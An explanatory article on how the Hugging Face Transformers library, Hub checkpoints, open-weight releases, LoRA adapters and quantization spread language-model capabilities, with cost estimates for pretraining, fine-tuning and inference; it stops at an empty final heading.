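# Hugging Face Transformers, Grover and the spread of language-model capabilities through open libraries and checkpoints

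## Language models, checkpoints and what it means to publish one

Hugging Face Transformers is an open-source library for loading, adapting and running language models that others have already trained. Hugging Face, the company behind it, also runs the Hub, a website where people publish and download such models. Grover is a language model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built in 2019 to write and detect fake news articles. Both date from the years when machine-written text spread beyond a few laboratories and anyone with a computer could try generating it.

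A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current language models use a neural-network design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Here, "transformer" in lower case refers to this design, and "Transformers" with a capital letter refers to the Hugging Face library.

### Predicting the next token

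Let x be a text that consists of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. A language model computes the probability of the whole text as a product, with one factor for each token given everything that comes before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

In an invented example with one token per word, a model gives "The" a probability of 0.04 as the opening word, "mayor" 0.002 after "The", and "resigned" 0.03 after "The mayor". Multiplying these gives "The mayor resigned" a probability of 0.0000024. That number is small because there are a great many possible three-word texts, and "The mayor banana" would have a far lower probability.

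Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) start from this formula in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. They note that the formula can be used both to write text and to judge existing text. To write, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. To judge an existing text, the program computes how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. So anyone who can run the model can also measure how well a given passage fits it.

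During training, an algorithm goes through real text and, at each position, adjusts the model slightly to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. That token is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and the training text can be enormous. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues followed links that Reddit users had posted and other users had rated well. This gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

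OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as "trained simply to predict the next word", yet the model could do several other tasks passably. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's 127,000 or more training examples. Radford and colleagues suspected that web text happens to contain many examples of such tasks, such as an article that quotes a sentence in French and then translates it, and that a large enough model learns the tasks because doing so improves its predictions. The results were uneven. OpenAI reported reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. Later models overcame these faults while keeping the same first training step. Deciding whether to publish a model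 is difficult because publication releases all its abilities together, and the developer may not know what they all are.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the checkpoint

Training a language model changes its weights, a long list of numbers. GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 117 million weights to about 1.5 billion. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, trains the model on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and trains the model further, at much lower cost, for one task or one kind of behaviour.

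BERT, a Google model, made this division of labour standard. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained two versions, with 110 and 340 million weights, on about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Unlike GPT-2, BERT learned mainly by predicting tokens from the text on both sides of them. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random for it to predict and hid most of them. BERT is therefore not a language model in the strict next-token sense and is badly suited to writing, but it is good at classifying texts, comparing sentences and finding the answer to a question in a passage.

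To build a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, someone can load BERT's weights and add one small layer on top, with a row of numbers for each label. For two labels, the larger BERT needs 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new numbers, in addition to its existing 340 million. Training on labelled reviews then adjusts all the weights slightly. This approach helped most where labelled examples were scarce. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with only 2,500 training examples, the larger BERT scored 70.1%, compared with 56.0% for OpenAI's first GPT.

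Pretraining takes far more computing time than fine-tuning. In the notes that accompanied the code, Google put pretraining at four days on 4 to 16 Cloud TPUs, the specialised processors that it rents out, and fine-tuning at an hour or less on one. Pretraining therefore takes between 384 and 1,536 processor-hours, compared with at most one for fine-tuning. The pretraining figures cover a single run and exclude the experiments that led up to it. Google expected that most researchers would never need to pretrain their own model.

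They would not need to, because all that computing produces a file called a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights that is ready to load. If each weight takes four bytes, the largest GPT-2 fills about six gigabytes, roughly the size of a high-definition film. Copying the file doesn't require repeating any of the training. The copy performs exactly as well as the original, and the original's owner loses only exclusivity. People with an internet connection and enough disk space can therefore get a model almost for free, even if it was expensive to train.

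The file can't be used alone. It needs code that arranges its numbers into the right network, and the input has to be in the same form as in training. *spaCy meets Transformers*, a 2019 post by Explosion, the makers of a language-processing library, shows how this form differs between models. GPT-2 splits the word "Laced" into "L" and "aced", while the common lower-case version of BERT keeps it whole as "laced". For classification, a special marker goes at the start of the text for BERT and at the end for XLNet, another model of the time. Getting such a detail wrong lowers accuracy, often with no error message.

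### What a developer can publish

"Releasing a model" may mean any of several things, and they give outsiders quite different powers.

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | Learn the method and try to rebuild the model | Many small details, the data and the money for a training run |
| Training code | Repeat or alter the procedure | The same data and enough computing power |
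| Training data | Inspect what the model learned from, or train a different model on it | The finished weights |
| Weights, with code to run them | Run, fine-tune, copy and pass on the model, in private | An account of how the weights came about |
| Paid access through an interface | Send in text and get text back, on the developer's terms | The weights themselves |

A developer can release any combination of these. In February 2019 OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper, the smallest model and code for generating text, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the larger weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places these choices on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open.

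Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary on that scale at the point where the weights become publicly downloadable. Before that point, the developer runs the model on its own machines and can update the safety filters, watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer or shut the service down. Afterward, it can do none of this to copies that other people hold. Those people can alter the model, host it themselves or pass it on, and the developer may never know. Deleting the original download page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, likewise calls open-weight releases irreversible, and adds that nobody has settled who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies such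 a model for a bad purpose.

Control through an interface also has limits. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, cites the person who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 after using ChatGPT, a closed model with a very easy interface. A developer that keeps its weights private can refuse requests, but it may not recognise the ones it should refuse. It can still change the rules afterwards, which it can't do for a published checkpoint.

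### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, sets a stricter test for AI. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. In practice this takes three ingredients:

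- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Under the definition's third ingredient, a developer who cannot share some of the data can instead fully describe its origin, selection and processing. A developer who lists publicly available data must state where to get it.

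An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer discloses nothing else. Many of the best-known downloadable models are open-weight but not open-source. In January 2025, OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations that manage open-source software, listed Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite among the models that don't meet the definition of open-source AI. Its examples of open-source AI included OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

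The stricter kind accounts for a shrinking share of downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of them Hugging Face employees, studied the Hub's download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Annotators checked what developers had disclosed about a sample of the most downloaded models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose training data was disclosed and available. In 2025 the share was just under 40%, and for the first time models with undisclosed data received more downloads. The Open Source Initiative also asks for the training code, which these figures don't cover, so the share that would meet all its requirements is probably smaller.

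How much the distinction matters depends on what one wants to do. A researcher who suspects that a model has memorised exam questions needs to see the training data, as does anyone who hopes to rebuild the model independently. Someone who only wants to generate text, or to fine-tune the model to behave differently, can manage with the weights and the code to run them. Open weights are therefore enough for capabilities to spread. This definition of open-source AI also requires the freedom to use a system "for any purpose", so a model whose licence forbids certain uses does not qualify.

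### Many models, many code bases

In 2018 and 2019, even publicly released models were hard to reuse because each laboratory wrote its own code in its own way. Google released BERT's code and weights in November 2018, and Devlin and Chang (2018), in *Open Sourcing BERT*, announced that anyone in the world could now train a first-rate question-answering system in about 30 minutes on a single Cloud TPU. GPT-2 followed in February 2019. BERT ran on TensorFlow, Google's software framework for neural networks, while many researchers used PyTorch, a rival framework from Facebook, and a model written for one did not load in the other. O'Reilly's *Hello Transformers*, a textbook chapter that Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf co-wrote, recalls that adapting the code released with a paper often took days of engineering. Wolf had a product to recommend, but Hugging Face's own early work supports his account.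 PyPI's *PyTorch Pretrained BERT* describes the company's first package, which contained operation-by-operation rewrites of BERT, the first GPT and a third model, Transformer-XL, along with checks that they scored about as well as the originals. That package grew into the Transformers library. Wolf, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *Transformers*, give the economic reason for the effort, which is that one pretraining run can serve many different tasks if people can get hold of the result and use it.

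Solaiman distinguishes availability from accessibility. An open-weight model may be useless to someone who lacks the hardware, a workable interface or the relevant skill, or whose language the model handles poorly. A free checkpoint saves its user the cost of pretraining, but they may still have to do the engineering, obtain labelled data and pay to run the model. How much it spares them may differ between a university group, a small company and a lone propagandist. What expense and work does sharing a model remove, and for whom? Once those barriers are gone, who can still refuse someone a capability or take it back?

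## How the Transformers library makes a published model usable

The Transformers library automatically builds the network that a checkpoint needs and converts text into the form used in training. Wolf and colleagues demonstrated the library in the 2020 version of their paper with FlauBERT, a French counterpart to BERT. In *FlauBERT*, Le, Vial and colleagues applied pretraining to French after earlier research had shown what it could do for English.

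### Publishing a model on the Hub

Anyone can open an account on the Hub and publish a model there. In 2020 an uploader ran a short command that packed up the three parts from which the library builds every model:

- a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and replaces each one with a number;
- a transformer, which turns those numbers into a vector (a row of numbers) for each token, and the vector depends on the surrounding text;
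- a head, which turns the vectors into an answer for one kind of task, such as a label for the whole text or a guess at a missing word.

The uploader may have trained the model with another tool and then converted the checkpoint. The Hub gives the model a web page and a name that combines the account name and the model name. FlauBERT's is flaubert/flaubert_base_uncased, where "uncased" means that the model ignores capitalization. The uploader can add a model card to the page, a document that describes the training, the datasets and any known biases. The library can load a model without a card. Wolf and colleagues also describe a box on the page where visitors could type text and see the model's output without installing anything.

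The files on FlauBERT's page, Hugging Face's *flaubert_base_uncased*, add up to 552 megabytes, nearly all of it weights.

| File | Size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 1.5 kB | The type of model and its dimensions |
| vocab.json | 1.56 MB | The number that stands for each token |
| merges.txt | 917 kB | Rules for joining letters into tokens |
| tokenizer_config.json | 70 bytes | Two settings: use lower case, and accept at most 512 tokens |
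| pytorch_model.bin | 550 MB | The weights |

The 550-megabyte file holds about 137 million weights at four bytes each. The other files in the table total only 2.5 megabytes, but without them an outside user would have to work out from the paper how to arrange the weights and prepare the text.

### Loading it in two lines

Someone who has installed the library can load FlauBERT with two lines of code, where "name" stands for the model's full Hub name in quotation marks:

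```
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(name)
```

Each line uses one of the library's Auto classes. A class is a template in the code for building one kind of object, and the library has separate classes for BERT, GPT-2, FlauBERT and hundreds of other designs. An Auto class selects the right one, so the user doesn't have to know which class a model needs. It reads the model_type entry in config.json, which is "flaubert" for FlauBERT, and finds the matching class in a long table that Hugging Face publishes in *Auto Classes*. If the entry is missing, the library tries to infer the type from the model's name.

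The first line builds the tokenizer. The library downloads config.json to find the model type, then fetches vocab.json, merges.txt and the 70-byte settings file. The tokenizer puts a sentence in lower case, breaks the words into letters, joins neighbouring pieces in the order given in merges.txt, and looks up each finished token's number in vocab.json. These numbers work only with a model trained on them. With the wrong tokenizer, the number for "puppet" might be the one the model was trained to use for "Tuesday", and the program would run normally but produce nonsense.

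The second line builds the network. The library reads the number of layers and their widths from config.json, creates a network of that shape with random weights, downloads the 550-megabyte file and replaces the random weights with the trained ones. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that this requires enough memory for two copies of the weights. For large models, the library can instead create a network without weights and then load the trained ones into it, which halves the memory needed.

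AutoModel loads the transformer without a head, the part needed to turn its output into an answer such as text or a label. The loaded model instead returns numbers that summarise what it has computed about each token in its context. In Hugging Face's course *Behind the pipeline*, a small model takes two short inputs of 16 tokens each and returns 768 numbers per token, or 24,576 in all.

Both lines also save what they download in a cache, a folder on the user's disk, so the program can load the model from there the next time it runs. The same function accepts a local folder in place of a Hub name, so a program can also run from a saved copy without the Hub.

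Users who download a model from the Hub again can get different files from the same two lines of code, because the Hub stores every version of a model's files and supplies the latest unless the user asks for a particular one. FlauBERT's weights have stayed the same for more than six years, but in February 2024 a Hugging Face employee corrected its tokenizer settings. People who worked offline with saved copies of the old settings still had the mistake.

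This works only for model architectures that the library includes. For any other architecture, the uploader can supply the model's code along with its weights. The user must then turn on the `trust_remote_code` option, which lets the uploader's code run on the user's machine.

### Same weights, different head

Hugging Face demonstrates the head's role with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Three lines load the same checkpoint for three tasks: writing text, classifying it, and finding answers in a passage. The lines differ only in the class name, for example AutoModelForCausalLM for writing and AutoModelForSequenceClassification for classifying. ("Causal" here means that the model predicts each token from the earlier ones alone.)

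The smallest GPT-2 shows what changes underneath. Its transformer produces a vector of 768 numbers, hᵢ, for the token at position i. A head that sorts texts into two groups has a row of 768 weights for each group, 1,536 in total. It multiplies each row with the vector of the last token, adds up the products, and so gets a score for each group. The head that writes text works the same way but has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Modular's *Language model head*, a programming tutorial, gives its size as 768 × 50,257, or 38.6 million weights. If w with the subscript v is the row for token v, the probability that v comes next is

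$$p(x_{i+1} = v \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i) = \frac{e^{w_v \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{u} e^{w_u \cdot h_i}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all 50,257 tokens and makes the probabilities add up to one. The library's generate function repeats this calculation for each new token. Hugging Face's shortcut for GPT-2 uses two lines of code to load the model and continue any opening the user types.

So changing the head can turn a classifier into a generator while the transformer's weights stay the same, provided the new head has trained weights. GPT-2's checkpoint already includes these for generating text, because the model was pretrained to predict the next token. The same 38.6 million weights turn tokens into vectors at the start and score tokens at the end. A classification head comes with no such training. In the list of BERT heads on PyPI, the classifier is marked "only initialized", meaning its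 weights are random, so its answers are worthless until someone trains it on labelled examples.

The transformer must also have learned the right task. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* attributes GPT-2's fluent writing to its training in next-token prediction. FlauBERT, like BERT, learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides, and the Hugging Face Hub lists it under "Fill-Mask". Such models do this well. In PyPI's example, BERT restores the second "Henson" when it is hidden in a pair of sentences about the puppeteer Jim Henson. But a model trained with text on both sides writes poorly when it has only the preceding text. On the Hub, the configuration file of a model derived from FlauBERT's cased version records this limitation in the entry `"causal": false`.

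It is therefore easy to turn a generator into a classifier, but not the reverse. Publishing a model like GPT-2 gives everyone a generator that they can also fine-tune into many classifiers, while a model like BERT can be made into classifiers but has little ability to write. Publishing only a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned as a classifier would do little to limit access to a generator. Fine-tuning changes the transformer's weights, so that version would probably write worse with its old head back on, but anyone who wanted a generator could download the original GPT-2.

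### From a port of BERT to version 5

The library began with Hugging Face's PyTorch version of BERT. Google announced this version on 5 November 2018 in the notes to its BERT code, which now open with *Smaller BERT Models* (2020). It could load Google's checkpoints and reproduce Google's results, though Google wasn't involved in making it. Hugging Face's *Releases* dates the first numbered release, named pytorch_pretrained_bert, to 17 November.

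According to PyPI, the internal values of the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions typically differed by less than a millionth. Users had to run a script to convert Google's checkpoint only once, and could then delete the TensorFlow files. Hugging Face did not translate Google's pretraining scripts. Pretraining BERT in a reasonable time required Google's TPUs, and the stable release of PyTorch did not yet run on them. From the start, the package helped people use and fine-tune models that a large company had paid to pretrain, but did much less for anyone who wanted to pretrain their own.

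In July 2019 Hugging Face renamed the package pytorch-transformers and counted 27 sets of pretrained weights in it, up from ten. An outside company, Deepset, had trained and contributed one of the additions, a German BERT. On 26 September 2019 Hugging Face gave the package its present name, Transformers. *State-of-the-art Natural Language Processing for TensorFlow 2.0 and PyTorch* (2019), Hugging Face's front page for the new release, gives both former names.

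The new release worked with both PyTorch and TensorFlow, which Synced (2019), a technology news site, considered its standout feature. Researchers generally found PyTorch easier for experiments, while companies often preferred TensorFlow for finished products. Users of the library could now train a model in PyTorch, save it and reload it in TensorFlow; previously they had no way to move a model between the two. By then the project had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site where users mark projects they like.

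Hugging Face published a release candidate, a near-final version for testing, for version 4 on 19 November 2020 and for version 5 on 1 December 2025. With the version 5 candidate, the company ended TensorFlow support, a feature that had drawn much attention in 2019, to concentrate on PyTorch. The final version 5 included 1,200 sets of code changes since the last release, according to NewReleases' *Transformers v5 release notes*.

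### One definition for many programs

Much of the software now used to train and run language models comes from groups other than Hugging Face. Unsloth and Axolotl are tools for fine-tuning, vLLM and SGLang are inference engines that run a model quickly for many users at once, and llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers. Each needs a model definition, the code that specifies a network's layers and the calculations inside them. If every group wrote its own definition of every new model, they would be duplicating work in the way Hugging Face had set out to end in 2018.

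Hugging Face says in *Transformers v5* (2025) that it wants the library to be the "source of truth" for these definitions. A developer adds a new architecture, or network design, to Transformers once, and the other programs build on that code. vLLM, for example, can take the network's structure from Transformers and add its own faster routines for memory and scheduling. According to Hugging Face, a model becomes available in vLLM and similar programs as soon as the library supports it. Chenyang Zhao of SGLang, quoted in the same post, expects the team to spend less time rewriting models and more time making them fast. InfoQ's *Transformers v5 Introduces a More Modular and Interoperable Core* also describes the library as shared infrastructure.

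Developers now often arrange for the library to support a model before they release it. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, which had held back the larger GPT-2 weights in 2019, released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. The same day, Hugging Face released a version of the library that could load them. The larger model has 117 billion weights, nearly 80 times as many as the largest GPT-2.

More recently, on 29 October 2026, Hugging Face added Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, to the library in version 5.22.0. According to the release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the model has about 1 trillion weights and uses roughly 50 billion of them to process each token. It accepts images as well as text. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own data centres. The makers of other tools can build on the library's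 definition of the model instead of working out the design themselves. Users still need the hardware to run it. Even at one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has.

That day's other release, version 5.21.1, shows a risk of depending on shared code. It repaired a fault in how the library handled certain configuration files. "We broke remote code loading in vllm", the developers wrote, and apologised. Users of vLLM may never have chosen to install Transformers. Mistral AI notes in its instructions for an earlier model, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, that installing vLLM should automatically install a recent version of Transformers too.

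Errors can also spread through copies of a model. On 1 May 2026, a pinned notice on the Hugging Face page for *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* announced a fix to the model's Transformers configuration and warned people who had converted, compressed or fine-tuned it. Correcting the original files doesn't correct existing copies, so anyone who had made one before the fix had to check it separately.

llama.cpp has a looser connection to the library. It is written in C++, a different programming language from the Python of Transformers, and so cannot simply borrow the code. Users convert a model's weights into GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads, and its developers write the network's definition again in C++, with the Transformers version as a reference. New models may therefore take longer to arrive there.

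Those developers now work for Hugging Face, which announced on 20 February 2026 in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF to ensure the long-term progress* (2026) that Georgi Gerganov, the creator of llama.cpp, was joining with the rest of the team. The programmer Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that Gerganov's program made it possible in March 2023 to run a large language model on consumer hardware. The original goal was to run one on a MacBook with each weight compressed to four bits, and Gerganov said he wrote the code in an evening. Willison had it running on a laptop the same month.

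The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp reports in *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026) that the two sides plan to keep llama.cpp open-source and community-led, with Hugging Face providing long-term funding and other resources. The engineers want llama.cpp to use the model definitions in Transformers so directly that supporting a new model takes little more than a click. If they succeed, a model small enough for home computers could be ready to run on them almost as soon as it is ready for data centres.

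One reader responded to the version 5 announcement by calling the library "pure control" and asking for plain PyTorch code for each model instead. The criticism is only partly fair, because the library's licence lets anyone copy and change the code, and nobody has to publish through it. But a developer who wants other people to use a new model quickly has a strong reason to make it work with Transformers, and Hugging Face decides what goes into the official version.

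### What the usage figures count

With version 5, Hugging Face published figures for the library's growth since version 4.

| | Version 4, November 2020 | Version 5 candidate, December 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs per day | 20,000 | More than 3 million | 150-fold |
| Architectures | 40 | More than 400 | 10-fold |
| Compatible checkpoints on the Hub | About 1,000 | More than 750,000 | 750-fold |

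The number of checkpoints grew far faster than the number of architectures, from about 25 per architecture in 2020 to nearly 1,900 in 2025. Most published models are therefore new weights for an architecture that the library already supports, and they need no new network code. According to Hugging Face's documentation for a 2026 version, there are more than 1 million checkpoints.

The starting figure for checkpoints is doubtful. In their 2020 paper, Wolf and colleagues counted 2,097 "user models" on the Hub, about twice the number the company now gives for that year. The two counts evidently follow different rules. The paper includes all user models, both pretrained and fine-tuned, while the company's figure covers community checkpoints that work with Transformers. Measured from 2,097, the growth would be about 360-fold instead of 750-fold. Growth is enormous by either count, but the exact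 multiple is unreliable.

The daily figure counts installations through pip, the standard program for adding packages to Python, and not users, since one person can cause many installations. Programmers often have a server test their code after every change, and the server may start from an empty machine and reinstall everything each time. The library's own developers worked this way. In *[BIG] name change*, the code change that renamed the package in July 2019, thomwolf (2019) edited a settings file that told test servers to install several other packages by pip before each run. Other projects' servers install Transformers in the same way, and a company that starts a hundred rented machines may add a hundred installs. People who install vLLM also add to the count, because Transformers is installed along with it.

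Install counts also miss some use, because a system image can include the library and thousands of machines can then run it after a single installation. Nor can we tell from an install whether anyone loaded a model, which model it was, or whether it generated text or classified it. The total of 1.2 billion installs to December 2025 equals only 400 days at the current daily rate, so a large part of it may be recent. The figures are good evidence that the library has become a routine component of other software, but they are little help in estimating how many people can now generate text who couldn't before.

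Download counts for individual models measure actual use somewhat better, though automated programs inflate them too. FlauBERT's developers still have an account on the Hub, and its page, Hugging Face's *Hang Le*, lists about 24,600 recent downloads of the uncased model and 100,000 of the cased one. These numbers are substantial for French models that date from 2020 and were not designed to generate text.

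The best early evidence of who uses the library comes from three cases that Wolf and colleagues describe, presumably chosen to show the library at its best. The Allen Institute for AI used the Hub to distribute SciBERT, a model for scientific text that it had pretrained itself. Researchers at New York University used the library to fine-tune many different models and compare them. Plotly, which makes software for charts and dashboards, wanted to summarise documents automatically without training a model. It searched the Hub for a model that someone had already fine-tuned for summarising, and put it into service without any expertise in machine learning.

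## What reusing a checkpoint saves, and what it does not

When Plotly started using a summarising model from the Hub, other people had already paid for its pretraining and fine-tuning, but Plotly still had to pay to run it on every document. Pretraining is a one-time cost for each model and adaptation is a one-time cost for each purpose, while running the model costs money for every token. A published checkpoint saves its users only the pretraining, which for most of them would be by far the largest cost. Low-rank adapters and quantization have made adapting and running a model much cheaper.

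### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb estimates the computing work of training from the size of the model and the amount of text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and C the number of operations, meaning single multiplications or additions. For each token, the program multiplies every weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Tracing the prediction error back through the network takes two more, and calculating how to correct each weight takes another two. Generating text with the finished model requires only the first two, so it takes about 2N operations per token. The rule ignores some work that grows with the length of the text.

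For a model with 7 billion weights, the rule gives these figures:

| Task | Tokens | Operations per weight and token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 6 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million | 6 | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Writing one article | 750 | 2 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

Fine-tuning takes 200,000 times less computation than pretraining. The model is the same size in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the amount of text.

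An Nvidia H100, a processor common in data centres, rents for about $3 an hour, according to Mintlify. If it sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated maximum, pretraining would take 58,000 processor-hours and cost about $175,000. Fine-tuning would take less than 18 minutes and cost about 90 cents. Both estimates cover one successful run and leave out failed attempts, data preparation and salaries.

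Running the model takes very little compute per article, but the total grows with each one. Generating about 40,000 articles of 750 tokens takes as many operations as fine-tuning. A hobbyist may never reach that point, but a company that summarises documents all day soon will.

Developers can reduce this running cost for everyone by spending more on pretraining. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that training tokens per active weight have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent open-weight models were trained on 20 times more text per weight than Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended in 2022. The Chinchilla ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text costs its developer more to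 train but is cheaper to run, and when the weights are public, much of that saving goes to people outside the developer's organization.

### Low-rank adapters

The 90-cent fine-tuning run doesn't fit in the processor's memory. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so the program must hold each weight, its latest correction and running averages of earlier corrections. This commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for 7 billion weights, but a standard H100 has only 80 gigabytes.

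In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a transformer's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W₀ is one of these, LoRA replaces it with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Only A and B, two thin matrices, change during training. The user chooses α, which scales the addition, and the rank r, which sets how thin the matrices are. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W₀. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that B normally starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

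A multiplication table shows why so few numbers can fill such a large matrix. A ten-by-ten table has 100 entries, but two lists of ten numbers are enough to rebuild it. Such a table has rank one. The product BA is a sum of eight tables of this kind, each built from its own two lists, so it can't represent every possible change to W₀. LoRA relies on the hypothesis, set out in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), that the changes fine-tuning needs are mostly this simple.

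Hu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that training 37.7 million adapter weights matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on two tests, one of writing database queries and one of judging whether a sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning trains about 4,600 times as many weights. The better-known figure of 10,000 times is for a smaller adapter, since the ratio depends on the rank and on which matrices are adapted. At two bytes per weight, the larger adapter takes up 75 megabytes and GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so one copy of the model can serve many purposes with a small file for each.

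LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Every token still passes through the whole model, and the error still passes back through it. The only computation it skips is the corrections to the frozen weights, about two of the six operations per weight for each token. But it avoids most of the memory that full fine-tuning needs beyond the weights themselves. A 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the adapter adds little, so the job can fit on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes if the training examples are short.

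*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises several later measurements in which LoRA scored slightly below full fine-tuning, a loss that the early measurements had missed. Some of the first comparisons had used the same examples to pick the best version of a model and to report its score, which inflates the score. When researchers used separate examples for the two steps and repeated each run 10 to 20 times, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Across more than 100 tasks on an older model, T5-base, the average loss was 1.96 points.

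The loss depends on what the model has to learn. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues compared adapters with full fine-tuning on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse at both instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on a large body of new text. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap only for instruction tuning. It also removes much of the saving, since a rank-256 adapter for the matrix above has 2.1 million weights, an eighth as many as the matrix itself. The changes made by full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, so Hu's hypothesis holds only approximately.

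Biderman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with LoRA learn less than fully fine-tuned models but keep more of what they learned in pretraining. LoRA therefore suits people who want an existing ability in a new form, such as answers in a certain tone or a fixed layout. Teaching a model a whole new field will probably require full fine-tuning and the hardware to run it.

### Quantization

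A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the program has to round. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, a converted version of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a format in which 32 neighbouring weights share one scale. Each weight becomes that scale times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If the scale is 1/16, a weight of 0.22 becomes 4/16, or 0.25. Each scale takes another eight bits, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight and brings the 3.5 gigabytes to about 3.7.

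Smaller weights also make the model faster on a home computer. To generate one token, the processor has to read every weight from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can generate at most seven tokens a second with the 16-bit model and about 28 with the 4-bit one.

Recent tests found little loss at 8 bits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the evaluators checked for damage by repeating two of Z.ai's own tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and reproduced the published scores.

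The evidence for 4 bits is harder to interpret. The converted Kimi K2.6 scored 89.05% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 89.62% for the official release. But the official release already stores most of its weights in 4 bits, and the converted version also rounds the intermediate results. The 0.57-point difference therefore measures the loss from moving to a harsher 4-bit format, not the loss from 16 bits. An exam with one short answer per question may also miss errors that would build up over a long piece of reasoning.

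For some of the largest models, that comparison hardly matters any more, because the developer does the rounding. Hugging Face names gpt-oss, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 among leading models released in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a larger Kimi model from July 2026, lists 4-bit weights and "quantization-aware training", which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. Moonshot started this after pretraining, at the first fine-tuning stage. People who download Kimi K3 at 4 bits get the model as its developer intended, and lose quality only if they compress it further.

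Adapters and quantization can also be combined. The frozen weights can stay at 4 bits while the adapter trains at 16, so a 7-billion-weight model can be fine-tuned on a modest graphics card.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

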